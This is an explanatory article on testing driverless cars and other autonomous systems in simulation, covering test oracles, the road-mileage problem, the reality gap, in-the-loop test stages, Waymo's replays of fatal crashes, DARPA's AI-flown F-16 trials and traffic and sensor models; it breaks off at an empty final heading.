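# Testing unsafe or unfinished autonomous systems in simulation

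## What a simulated test is and why physical testing is not enough

Simulation-based testing means running an autonomous system in a virtual environment and judging how it behaves, before or alongside physical tests. Developers of driverless cars, drones and robots rely on it heavily, and it also applies to AI software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A system that may still be dangerous can crash on a virtual street without hurting anyone. But how useful the results are depends on how closely the simulation matches the real world.

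### One test from start to verdict

Suppose a developer uses simulation to test whether a driverless car will brake for a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked van. The car's driving software is the *system under test*, which means the autonomous system, or part of it, whose behaviour is being tested. The street, the van, the pedestrian, the rain, and the car's own sensors, tyres and brakes exist only as models. Those models and the software that runs them make up the *virtual test environment*.

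The simulator first loads a *scenario*, a description of the place, the conditions, the other actors and what they do over time. In this scenario, the car is driving at 50 km/h on a wet city street, and the pedestrian steps into its lane when the car is 25 metres away and stops there. Wet city streets should fall within the car's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its developer intends it to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. If they don't, the car arguably shouldn't be driving there, and the developer needs a different test.

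Next the simulator computes what the car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would register, and passes the data to the driving software. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how that software is usually divided. Perception identifies the van and the pedestrian, localisation estimates where the car is, planning chooses a manoeuvre, and control turns the manoeuvre into steering and braking commands. Some newer systems replace part or all of this chain with one learned model. Both kinds of system output a command, such as full braking. The simulator then calculates how much speed the car loses, moves the car and everyone else forward by a fraction of a second, and computes new sensor data. This cycle repeats until the car has stopped or hit someone.

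A rule then converts the record of the run into a *test verdict*, pass or fail. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this rule an oracle and write a test as (S, E, T, O), for the subject, its environment, its task and the oracle. In ordinary software testing, an engineer can check that a function adding two and three returns five, but an oracle for driving is harder to write because driving rarely has one right answer. The rule "Fail if the car touches the pedestrian" passes a car that stops two centimetres short, a car that brakes so hard that the driver behind runs into it, and a car that never sets off. To fix each of these problems, someone has to choose a threshold, such as a minimum distance, a maximum deceleration or a time limit for the trip. Birchler and colleagues add that safety metrics do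 not always match people's sense of what was safe, and they think human evaluators are still necessary.

The pedestrian example is a *closed-loop test*, meaning that the system's actions change what it encounters next. If the car brakes early, the next image shows the pedestrian further away than it would have otherwise. In an *open-loop test*, the system responds to fixed recorded inputs that its actions cannot change. For instance, the developer could feed the software camera footage from an earlier drive and check whether it detects a pedestrian and signals the car to brake. This is a reasonable way to examine perception, and the images can be real, but it doesn't show the consequences of the system's actions. Software that steers slightly too far left on every frame never has to recover from drifting, because the footage continues down the middle of the lane. The two kinds of test can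 therefore identify different inputs as causing failures, as Lambertenghi and colleagues report.

A simulated test can also include physical equipment. Developers using *in-the-loop testing* connect a model, the software, the hardware or the whole vehicle to a simulated environment. For example, a real car on an empty track can brake for a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor data.

### Why developers simulate

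Road tests can cause harm because they expose other people to the very failures that the developer is looking for. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation (an American research institute), describes the standard precaution, which is to have a trained operator behind the wheel, ready to take over. When the operator does take over, engineers work out afterwards what the car would have done otherwise, so the most dangerous seconds of a road test often have to be reconstructed anyway.

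Physical testing is also not enough because some dangerous situations are rare. A test car might drive for a very long time before a pedestrian freezes 25 metres in front of it in the rain, and the engineers can then observe the event only once. A simulator can produce the situation on demand and repeat it with the same timing after the engineers have changed the braking logic, so they can attribute any difference in the outcome to their change. This only works if the simulator gives the same result for the same input. Some do not. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that repeated runs of one scenario can come out differently, so a developer has to check for this before drawing conclusions from a single comparison.

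Testers can also run a thousand copies of a simulation at once, each with a slightly different distance, speed or rainfall, while a physical car covers one stretch of road at a time. The computing costs are not trivial, however. Birchler and colleagues point out that cheaper simulations tend to be less realistic, so a fixed budget buys either many crude runs or fewer realistic ones.

### The mileage problem

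This matters more because road testing alone, even with patience, can't establish before release how safe a vehicle is, as measured by deaths. Kalra and Paddock made this argument in 2016 using simple arithmetic.

Let *r* be the true number of deaths per mile, and assume that every mile is equally risky and independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

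A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* needs a clean record so long that a fleet with a rate of exactly *r* would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

The natural benchmark is the death rate for human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. This makes *r* 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving around the clock, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, and they would have to do it without a death.

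The required mileage has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency, puts the latest full-year rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), which would give 294 million. The half-year figure is not quite comparable because the rate is usually lower in the first six months than in the last six. Still, it illustrates that as human drivers get safer, a machine needs more miles to show that it is no worse.

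The smallest requirement is 3/r miles, which assumes that nobody dies during testing and shows only that the death rate is below a limit. One death raises the requirement to about 4.7/r, or about 435 million miles at the 2013 rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and how much it would take to have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers if it is in fact 20% safer. The last column below repeats the calculations for a much larger fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

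| What the miles have to show | Miles needed | 100 cars, day and night | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate at most 1.09 per 100 million miles, with no deaths observed | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| Death rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years | 54 years |

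The no-failure calculation requires fewer miles for more common events. It requires 3.9 million miles for injuries, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million miles for crashes, at 190 reported per 100 million miles. A developer can drive that far, so road testing can still be useful, but it cannot establish the rate of the rarest and worst outcomes before the public is exposed to them.

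Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's driverless-car project, now reports driving slightly more than four million miles a week. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance required at the 2025 rate. When Kalra and Paddock wrote about Google's fleet in 2016, it had driven 1.3 million miles.

I still don't think road testing is a good way to decide whether to release a system, because Waymo drove those miles after release, with the public in the cars and on the streets around them. Waymo describes the data as retrospective validation and says it judges readiness by other methods. The comparison with the national rate is also loose. As Quartz (2026) noted, Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, whereas the national figure also includes rural highways and motorcycles.

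A larger fleet only partly solves the problem of software changes. The derivation treats *r* as fixed, so it assumes that the system doesn't change, but developers change their software all the time. Suppose that after 200 million clean miles, engineers retrain the perception model to recognise cyclists better at night. The new model may also have become slightly worse at recognising pedestrians in the rain, and the earlier miles cannot rule this out because the old model drove them. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that software changes *can* require renewed evidence. Correcting a label on the passenger's screen presumably does not, and developers don't discard the whole record after a small change. But someone has to argue that the old evidence still applies, and where that argument fails, the number of miles that count as evidence falls towards zero. Developers cannot feasibly redrive 272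 million miles for each new version, but they can rerun a large set of simulated scenarios.

### The reality gap and the two wrong verdicts

Kalra and Paddock listed virtual testing among several methods that could supplement road testing, and they warned that uncertainty would remain even with all of them. One reason is that driving the required 275 million fatality-free miles in a simulator would put a ceiling only on the death rate in the simulator. Whether the same ceiling holds on the road depends on how well the simulator predicts what happens there, which the formula does not account for.

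The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. It arises because every model simplifies reality. *Fidelity* is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing, so a simulator can reproduce images accurately but braking poorly. A simulation that looks unrealistic may still give the right answer. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulated scene and mark four visible differences, including the road markings and the general look of the image, but they say separate investigation is needed to establish whether such differences affect the car's behaviour or the test's verdict.

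The simulated test with the pedestrian in the rain can give the wrong answer. Suppose the car takes half a second to react. If the simulator's tyre model lets it brake at 7 metres per second squared, it stops after about 21 metres and passes the test with 4 metres to spare. If the real wet road allows only 5, the car needs about 26 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 13 km/h. These numbers are invented, but other simulated tests can create the same *false confidence*, where a system passes in simulation but would fail in reality.

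The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality. For example, the simulator may draw the pedestrian's dark coat so poorly that the perception software misses him, even though a real camera would have given the software enough information to detect him. The engineers may then spend a week trying to fix the software when the defect is in the simulator.

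Running more simulations reduces *sampling error*, the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of runs, but it doesn't reduce *model error*, which comes from a wrong or incomplete simulation. For example, a million runs with the wrong tyre grip would give a very precise but inaccurate estimate of how the real car behaves.

False confidence is more dangerous than a false alarm, mainly because a developer may put the car on the road after a false pass, and someone may get hurt. A false alarm usually just wastes time and money, but it can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock, discussing the equivalent errors in statistical tests of road data, point out that failing to recognise a safer vehicle delays its introduction and prolongs the risks that human drivers pose. They still find it more worrying to conclude wrongly that a vehicle is safer than human drivers.

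Engineers are also more likely to notice a false alarm than false confidence. When a simulated test fails, they replay the run, look at the images and perhaps try the manoeuvre on a closed track, which gives them a fair chance of finding the mistake. They examine passes much less closely, partly because there are so many. A crash may be the first sign of false confidence unless the developer repeats some of the passed scenarios with a physical car.

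## When to start and what an unfinished system can be tested for

A developer can begin testing in simulation before a physical car exists, using only a rule for choosing actions and a rough model of the vehicle. *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods* (Freyer and Düser, 2023) describes the usual progression. At first only simple models of the system exist, and there may be no hardware, so the testing is entirely virtual. Later, developers can replace models with physical parts and get more robust results. Developers therefore have little reason to wait, but what a result means depends on which parts of the system were real when the test ran.

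### The stages in order

Engineers name the simulated stages after the part of the system that they connect to the simulation. Two physical stages follow.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing | The driving logic, the car and the street | Engineers' time and a little computing |
| Software in the loop | The driving software | The onboard computer, the sensors, the car and the street | More computing, plus the work of building sensor and traffic models |
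| Hardware in the loop | The software and the onboard computer, sometimes with other parts | The sensor signals, the rest of the car and the street | A test bench, which usually runs no faster than real time |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole car, on rollers or an empty track | The pedestrians and traffic | A car, a rig or track, and staff |
| Closed track | The car, its sensors and the road | Nothing, though dummies and hired drivers play the other road users | Track time, equipment and staff, for one run at a time |
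| Supervised operation | Everything, including the public | Nothing | A fleet, trained operators and some risk to other people |

Suppose a team is designing emergency braking for the scenario with the pedestrian and the van. At the model-in-the-loop stage, the braking logic is a few equations or a diagram that a computer can run. One candidate rule is to brake fully once the car is 1.5 seconds from hitting someone. At 50 km/h the car covers about 21 metres in that time, but on the slippery road in the earlier example it needs about 26 metres to stop, so the rule brakes too late. Careful programming would not fix this because the error is in the rule itself, and the team has found it before writing any code for the car. Before moving on, the team should show that the logic works at every speed and in every road condition in the operational design domain. It should also write down what the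 logic assumes, such as a half-second reaction time, because later stages test those assumptions.

At the software-in-the-loop stage, the actual driving code replaces the model. Tests can now expose programming mistakes, such as passing a distance in feet to a module that uses metres, or code that crashes when two pedestrians appear at once. This stage also suits running many tests in parallel. The team can move on when the code makes the same decisions as the model wherever the two should agree, and repeated runs of a test give the same verdict.

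Hardware-in-the-loop testing mostly checks timing. A planner that takes 50 milliseconds on an engineer's workstation may take 250 on the car's computer, which also has to process the camera images. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost 3 metres in the extra 200 milliseconds. The bench can also expose faulty connections and overloaded memory. Before moving on, the team should show that even the slowest reaction it measures stays within the half second assumed in the logic.

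With the whole vehicle in the loop, the car's own brakes have to stop its full weight. The team may discover that the brakes take longer to build pressure than they did in the model, or that the nose of the car dips and tilts the camera towards the road. The measured stopping distance should match the simulated one before the team moves on. If it doesn't, the team has to correct the model and rerun the earlier tests that relied on it.

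On a closed track, the sensors now measure physical objects, so low sun, tyre spray and a dummy's dark coat can all cause problems. Freyer and Düser say that a proving ground involves the least abstraction and the most effort of the test environments they compare. The car should pass the staged scenarios here, and the safety operator should practise taking over, because the operator will have to protect the public in the next stage.

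Supervised operation exposes the system to people whose behaviour is unscripted, which gives the team new scenarios to simulate. Removing the operator afterwards requires far stronger evidence and, as the mileage calculations showed, supervised driving alone can't provide enough evidence about the rate of deaths.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the name of a stage does not determine which parts of a test are real. They therefore classify the scenario, the other actors, perception, localisation, actuation (steering, braking and vehicle dynamics) and the control computer separately, and a developer reporting a result could sensibly do the same. One team's hardware-in-the-loop bench may include a physical brake system, for instance, while another's has only a computer. The boundaries between stages are also shifting. Freyer and Düser note that engineers can increasingly emulate the hardware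 in software and run it on a server farm. This makes it cheaper to run many tests, but it also replaces a real part with a model.

### What early testing buys

The most obvious benefit is that design faults are cheap to fix while the design exists only as a file. At 80 km/h, the car in the wet-road example needs about 60 metres to stop. If the planned sensor can detect pedestrians only up to 50 metres away, even a very crude simulation will reveal the problem, and the team can choose another sensor or a lower top speed before ordering a thousand sensors.

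Engineers can also use *fault injection*, in which they deliberately introduce a fault, such as a frozen camera image, a late lidar message or a brake that delivers half the requested force, and check how the system handles it. Halving a real car's braking force just as a person steps in front of it would be too dangerous. In a simulator, engineers can introduce the fault at exactly that moment, then repeat the test with the fault a tenth of a second later.

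Deciding which faults to inject is difficult. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on military software, recommends deriving scenarios from models of faults and threats. Engineers can build such models by working out how each component could fail and what would happen next. The same analysis helps designers decide where the system needs a fallback, such as slowing down when a camera stops working. It also makes the list of faults more complete, but engineers still can't inject a fault that nobody thought of. They can also simulate a fault inaccurately. For example, they might simulate a loose camera cable as a frozen image when the real image may flicker, and software that handles a frozen image correctly may not handle a flickering one.

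The third benefit lasts as long as the developer keeps changing the system. A *regression suite* is a fixed set of scenarios that developers rerun after every change to check that what used to work still works. Sofia and colleagues include retraining and sensor replacement among the changes that call for new evidence. Freyer and Düser describe an automated version, in which any change to the requirements, software or hardware triggers simulation of a predefined set of scenarios.

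Such a suite needs maintenance. If the developer fits new brakes but leaves the old brake model in the simulator, the suite keeps testing the old car. Freyer and Düser add that there are soon too many results for people to check, so a program has to pick out the critical ones. They also want developers to store every result with the exact versions of the tools that produced it. Then, if a tyre model turns out to be wrong, the developer can work out which earlier passes depended on it.

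### Perfect parts that do not exist

An unfinished system can't drive on its own, so engineers use stand-ins for the missing parts, and the easiest stand-in to build is often a perfect one. If the pedestrian detector isn't ready, for example, the simulator can give the planner the exact position of every pedestrian, which it already has because it placed them. But the test then measures how the car would drive with perfect perception, which no real car will have.

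Suppose the planner, given perfect perception, fails in 1 run out of 1,000. The team later finishes the real detector, which misses 1 pedestrian in 200. Assume that each run contains one pedestrian, that the car hits every pedestrian it misses, and that the planner otherwise performs as before. The chance of failure is then

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.001) ≈ 0.006,

or about 1 in 167. The complete car fails six times as often as the simulated tests suggested. This is a model error, so more runs with perfect perception would not have revealed it.

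The perfect stand-in can also lead the team to work on the wrong part. If engineers halve the planner's failure rate, the simulated failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the complete car's rate falls only from 1 in 167 to 1 in 182. Halving the number of missed pedestrians instead would bring the car's rate to 1 in 286 but leave the simulated rate unchanged. For the same reason, a regression suite that gives the planner perfect positions can't detect that a retrained detector has become worse.

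These figures are invented, and the assumptions behind them are crude. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't always hit them. If it hit them only one time in five, the complete car would fail about once in 500 runs, still twice the simulated rate. Other simplifications make the estimate too optimistic. Real detectors also report pedestrians late or lose track of them for half a second, and a planner that has only received perfect positions may respond badly. Detectors are likely to miss more people in the dark and the rain, and the car needs more room to stop in the rain.

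A failure with a perfect stand-in for perception is more informative than a pass. If the car hits a pedestrian even though the planner always had the pedestrian's exact position, a real detector is unlikely to help, and the engineers can start looking for the fault in the planner or the vehicle model. A pass shows only that the planner works when perception is accurate.

The team can make the stand-in less perfect by injecting faults. Once a detector exists, engineers can measure how often it misses people and how late it reports them, then feed similar errors to the planner. Before then, they can work backwards from a target failure rate. If the complete car may fail at most once in 500 runs and the planner fails once in 1,000, the detector can miss about 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The detector in the example would have to be five times better, which the team can know before anyone builds it.

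### Replaying fatal crashes

Some tests can only be run in simulation because nobody could stage them physically. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports how Waymo's driving software performed in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, part of which was in the company's robotaxi service area. The software was already finished. According to *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo's blog post announcing the study, the same version was in use on the road.

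The team began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. It obtained the necessary records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed. It then excluded roles its car could not take, such as motorcyclist, pedestrian or heavy vehicle, and roles on unmapped routes or roads with speed limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 roles to simulate, because in some crashes the software could replace either driver.

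An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the vehicles' data recorders. The firm did not know that Waymo would run the simulations or what they were for.

Scanlon and colleagues chose the starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Just putting the software in the human driver's place would not have tested much, because if the human had been speeding, a car that kept to the limit would reach the junction later, when the other car might already have gone. The researchers also had the other driver take no evasive action, even where the real driver had braked or swerved, which generally makes the test harder. They ran each case five times and counted the worst outcome.

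| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, who had to react to that move | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another car hit the simulated Waymo car from behind. In the four that became less severe, a vehicle turned left across its path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 48% to 37% in one of these and from 11% to 0.7% in another. The software avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without hard braking or swerving.

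The perfect score in the initiator role shows only that the software didn't repeat the mistakes of the human initiators, who had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned into gaps that were too small. Testing on a collection of human crashes can't show what mistakes the software makes that humans don't, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge.

The responder results are more informative, but the comparison is biased against humans because the collection includes only crashes that the human responder failed to avoid. It omits the many occasions on which a driver braked in time. The results therefore don't show that the software avoids 82% of the fatal crashes that a typical attentive driver would have.

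The study also used an idealised stand-in for the sensors, though not a perfect one. It had a limited range and realistic delays, but it reproduced average sensor performance, so the simulated sensors never performed unusually badly. Other traffic was mostly absent because the police records did not describe it, so no passing lorry hid a turning car. The team simulated only one reconstruction of almost every crash, and some collisions were avoided so narrowly that a small change in speed or position could have caused them.

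Waymo itself supplied the software, the simulator, the selection rules and the scoring. Hiring a firm that did not know the purpose removed one opportunity for bias, but outsiders still could not repeat the simulations without Waymo's software. Waymo's blog post also made a stronger claim than its paper. The post announced that the software had avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes in which its vehicle was not struck from behind, while the paper warned readers not to treat the results as a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety.

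*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, addressed the lopsided comparison by testing the software against a model of a sober driver who always has their eyes on the danger. In 16 simulated conflicts from the Chandler crashes, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model driver reduced it by 84%. This advantage is much smaller than the 2021 figures might suggest, but the standard is also higher, since no real driver is always attentive. A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence, and Waymo was still testing its own system.

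### Changing the software between flights

Developers of military aircraft have moved back and forth between simulation and reality much faster. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution programme to develop AI agents for close-range air combat, or dogfights. In 2020, one agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. By December 2022, agents were flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board who could take over.

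According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams in the programme worked through software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop simulation before live flight. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December in which its own agents and agents from DARPA's programme flew against simulated opponents. These were in effect vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which the aircraft was real but could not collide with its opponent.

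The programme's manager said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team had met no major problems but had found some differences from the simulated results. The engineers could respond quickly. An official from AFRL's programme said his team could update an agent using flight data and fly the new version within hours. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes a daily cycle in which engineers in DARPA's programme retrained the AI, updated the flight control laws overnight and reprogrammed the aircraft for the next morning. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. By September 2023, the agents were flying mock dogfights against an F-16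 with a human pilot, at distances down to 2,000 feet, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off.

It is less clear how much simulated retesting each update received. The agents learned in simulation and were presumably retrained there, but training in a simulator is not the same as passing a test in one. Johns Hopkins APL, which coordinated the software changes for each of DARPA's flight tests, says it looked for possible problems before a May 2024 flight that carried the Secretary of the Air Force. Neither APL nor AFRL says which simulated tests an updated agent had to repeat before it flew again. The team could probably use a shorter check than the maker of a driverless car, because the safety pilot could independently disengage the AI if an update went wrong, and a car without an operator has no such backup.

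*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* notes that the X-62A did not yet integrate real-world sensors, so the early dogfights did not test whether an agent could use such sensors to find its opponent. This has begun to change. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent on the same aircraft processed live targeting data and carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights.

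## Building the virtual test environment

Every virtual test environment leaves something out. The early AI dogfights, for example, left out the sensors a fighter would use to find its opponent. Developers have to choose omissions that won't change the answer to the question they are testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish six parts of a test environment, and a developer can spend a little or a lot on each.

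| Part | Cheap version | What it leaves out | Costly version | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A flat road with a weather setting | Slopes, potholes, worn markings, puddles | A real street rebuilt from maps, aerial images or recordings | Anything new since the survey, such as roadworks |
| Actors | Traffic that repeats a recording | Any reaction to the tested car | Traffic controlled by a learned model | Rare behaviour, such as a driver looking at a phone |
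| Perception | A list of nearby objects and their positions | Whatever makes objects hard to detect | Simulated camera and lidar data | Materials and sensor faults that nobody modelled |
| Localisation | The car's exact position | Satellite and map errors | Simulated satellite signals, motion sensors and map matching | Unusual signal reflections, outdated maps |
| Actuation | A constant rate of braking | Brake delay, changes in grip, weight shifting forwards | A detailed model of the tyres, brakes and suspension | Wear, and the state of the road on the day |
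| Control hardware | A workstation with no time limit | Computing delays | The car's own computer, or an emulation with measured delays | Rare overloads |

The parts of the simulation also have to be consistent with one another. Rain should blur the camera images, weaken the lidar signal, lengthen stopping distances and make other drivers slow down. If the simulator only draws raindrops on the images, the car will still handle as it would on a dry street.

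### Recorded and reactive traffic

The easiest way to add other road users to a test is *log replay*, in which the simulator moves cars, cyclists and pedestrians as they moved in a recording of a real drive. Their behaviour is real, including odd things no programmer would have thought of, but they can't react to the tested car.

Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 50 km/h, braked for a red light and stopped, and the car behind stopped 3 metres from its rear bumper. In the simulation, the tested car brakes equally hard but starts one second earlier, so it stops about 14 metres short of where the recorded car did. The car behind, replayed from the recording, still drives to its recorded position, 11 metres past the tested car's rear bumper, and the simulator reports a collision. A real driver would almost certainly have braked, so this is a false alarm triggered by the tested car's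 cautious braking.

*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021), from Lyft's self-driving division, compared log replay with reactive traffic, in which a neural network trained on 1,000 hours of driving controlled the other road users. Replayed cars hit the car driven by Lyft's planner from behind 60 times, while reactive cars did so twice. Some of the 60 collisions were false alarms, but others happened because the planner failed to set off at a green light, which was a real fault. Reactive cars waited behind it, so those collisions disappeared and the number of errors classed as passiveness rose from 32 to 124.

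That increase was larger than the total number of rear collisions, and investigating it revealed a fault that log replay had hidden. The planner would not start at a junction until the cars around it moved. In a replay they always moved, because they had done so in the recording. Log replay can therefore cause false confidence as well as false alarms. Bergamini and colleagues found that their reactive simulated drivers also tended to wait for others, so in some of the 124 cases the planner and the traffic may have been waiting for each other.

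A cheaper way to make traffic react is to give each driver a formula. The nuPlan benchmark, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes, uses the Intelligent Driver Model. In its usual form, this sets a car's acceleration to

a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where a_max is the car's maximum acceleration, v is its speed, v₀ is the speed its driver wants, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* is the gap the driver would like. The desired gap grows with speed and when the car is closing in. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. If the tested car brakes in front of it, s shrinks, s\* grows and the follower brakes too.

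The formula takes almost no computation, but the simulated drivers that follow it are never distracted. A planner that brakes sharply for no reason may therefore get through thousands of tests without being hit. In nuPlan, the formula controls only vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording, so a pedestrian may walk into the side of a car that has stopped where no car originally stood.

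Reactive traffic can produce more collisions than a replay. *REINS* (2026) reports tests of two planners on recorded motorway traffic. When nearby cars followed the formula instead of the recording, one planner's collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94% and the other's from 12.78% to 15.36%. The first planner had the lower rate in both tests, so the type of traffic would not have changed a developer's choice between the two, but it would have changed the estimated collision rate of each.

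Learned traffic models may react more naturally, but they still make mistakes. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departed from its recorded path and other road users had to react. Log replay led to a collision with the car in 83% of the scenarios. On average, 0.98 road users per scenario were at fault for hitting the car under log replay, compared with 0.14 under the best learned model and 0.62 under the worst. These rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because the researchers selected scenarios with a conflict and the tested car followed a fixed path without trying to avoid collisions. But they also checked by hand that the other road users could reasonably avoid the conflict, so even the best model made errors that a competent driver would not.

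Developers often score traffic models by how closely the simulated cars follow a recording, but this is a poor guide to how well the cars react. A model called MTR strayed further from the recorded paths than one called CTG (2.5 metres on average, against 1.9), yet it caused less than a quarter as many collisions with the tested car. However, MTR's vehicles exceeded the researchers' steering limits 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the recorded vehicles. Developers should check for such impossible movements before blaming the tested car for a crash.

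### Modelling what the sensors register

The simplest model of perception is a stand-in like the one described earlier, which gives the planner a list of objects with errors added. *REINS* includes a test of this kind, with random noise in the observed values. At the highest noise level, one planner's collision rate rose from 5.7% to 8.1% and the other's from 12.8% to 19.9%. Such a test quickly shows how much a planner depends on accurate data, but real perception errors tend to be less random. A parked van can hide a pedestrian for two seconds, or the software can confuse two cyclists who cross paths. The noise test in *REINS* leaves out both kinds of error, as well as mistakes in the map.

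To test the detector itself, the simulator has to produce sensor data. A *physics-based sensor model* calculates this from the shapes and materials in the scene. For a camera, it works out how much light reaches the lens from each surface, then adds effects such as blur and noise. For lidar, it follows each laser pulse to the first surface it meets and calculates how much light returns. In simplified form, the returning power is proportional to

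ρ e^(−2αR) / R²,

where ρ is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, R is the distance and α is how strongly the air absorbs or scatters the light. A dark coat that reflects 5% of the light sends back an eighth as much as a pale one that reflects 40%. In fog with an α of 0.01 per metre, only 37% of the light survives the trip to a pedestrian 50 metres away and back. If too little light returns, the real lidar registers nothing. A cheap model that calculates only distances would show the pedestrian clearly regardless of the coat or the fog.

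Physics-based models can simulate weather, reflectivity and missing points, and Lambertenghi and colleagues describe work that calibrates or checks these models against real lidar measurements. But someone has to build every object in the scene and specify its material. The results also tend to look artificial. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that images from classical simulators such as CARLA, the most widely used in this field, often differ from real camera data.

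*Neural rendering* builds the test environment from recordings of a real street. A program adjusts a three-dimensional representation of the street until it reproduces the recorded images. In 3D Gaussian splatting, the representation is a huge number of coloured, partly transparent blobs. In a neural radiance field, it is a neural network that gives the colour and density at each point. The simulator can then calculate what a camera slightly further left would have recorded. This works well near the recorded route, but the recording contains no information about the far side of a parked van or a side street that the recording car never entered. Turning a street recorded at noon into a convincing night scene is also difficult.

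A *generative world model* fills in what the recording lacks. It is a neural network trained on large amounts of video to predict the next images from the previous ones and the car's movement. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how to run one in a closed loop. The world model generates simulated views from the car's cameras, a driving model uses them to choose a path, and the world model generates new views along that path. The longer the loop runs, the further both models get from recorded data, because the driving model is responding to generated images and the world model is building on its own earlier predictions.

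Errors can therefore accumulate. *ZYT-World* (2026) lists three requirements that are still hard to meet in practice: reproducing the car's actual set of cameras, responding quickly while staying stable over long runs, and keeping a place the same when the car returns by a different route. If a pedestrian crossing disappears while the car drives around the block, the test is no longer fair.

The world model may also have to predict how other road users react to the car. *ReactDrive* (2026) changed the car's actions in generated videos and examined whether the other road users responded, partly by asking people which videos they preferred. This can expose obvious errors, such as a van that appears from nowhere, but it is much less likely to show whether a real driver would have braked half a second sooner.

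Image-quality scores are also weak evidence. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), for example, reports two scores that compare the statistical properties of generated and real footage but don't measure whether a car would drive the same way in both. The review *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) finds that claims about how well such models perform under new conditions often rest on indirect measures and a narrow range of tests.

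*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) includes a more useful check, of a different world model. The researchers gave a planner real images and simulated versions of them, then compared its plans. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of only 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of the images. This is encouraging, but the planner made a new plan about every half-second, so a 1% disagreement rate would mean roughly one different decision per minute. The check also needs real images, which don't exist once the car leaves the recorded route. The other road users in these simulations still followed their recorded paths.

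Another option is to compare simulators. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces a reconstruction-based sensor simulator with a generative one and keeps the driving model and the rest of the software the same. Any consistent difference in driving then comes from the sensor data. Similar driving in both simulators would be harder to interpret, because both can make the same mistake.

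### The Waymo World Model

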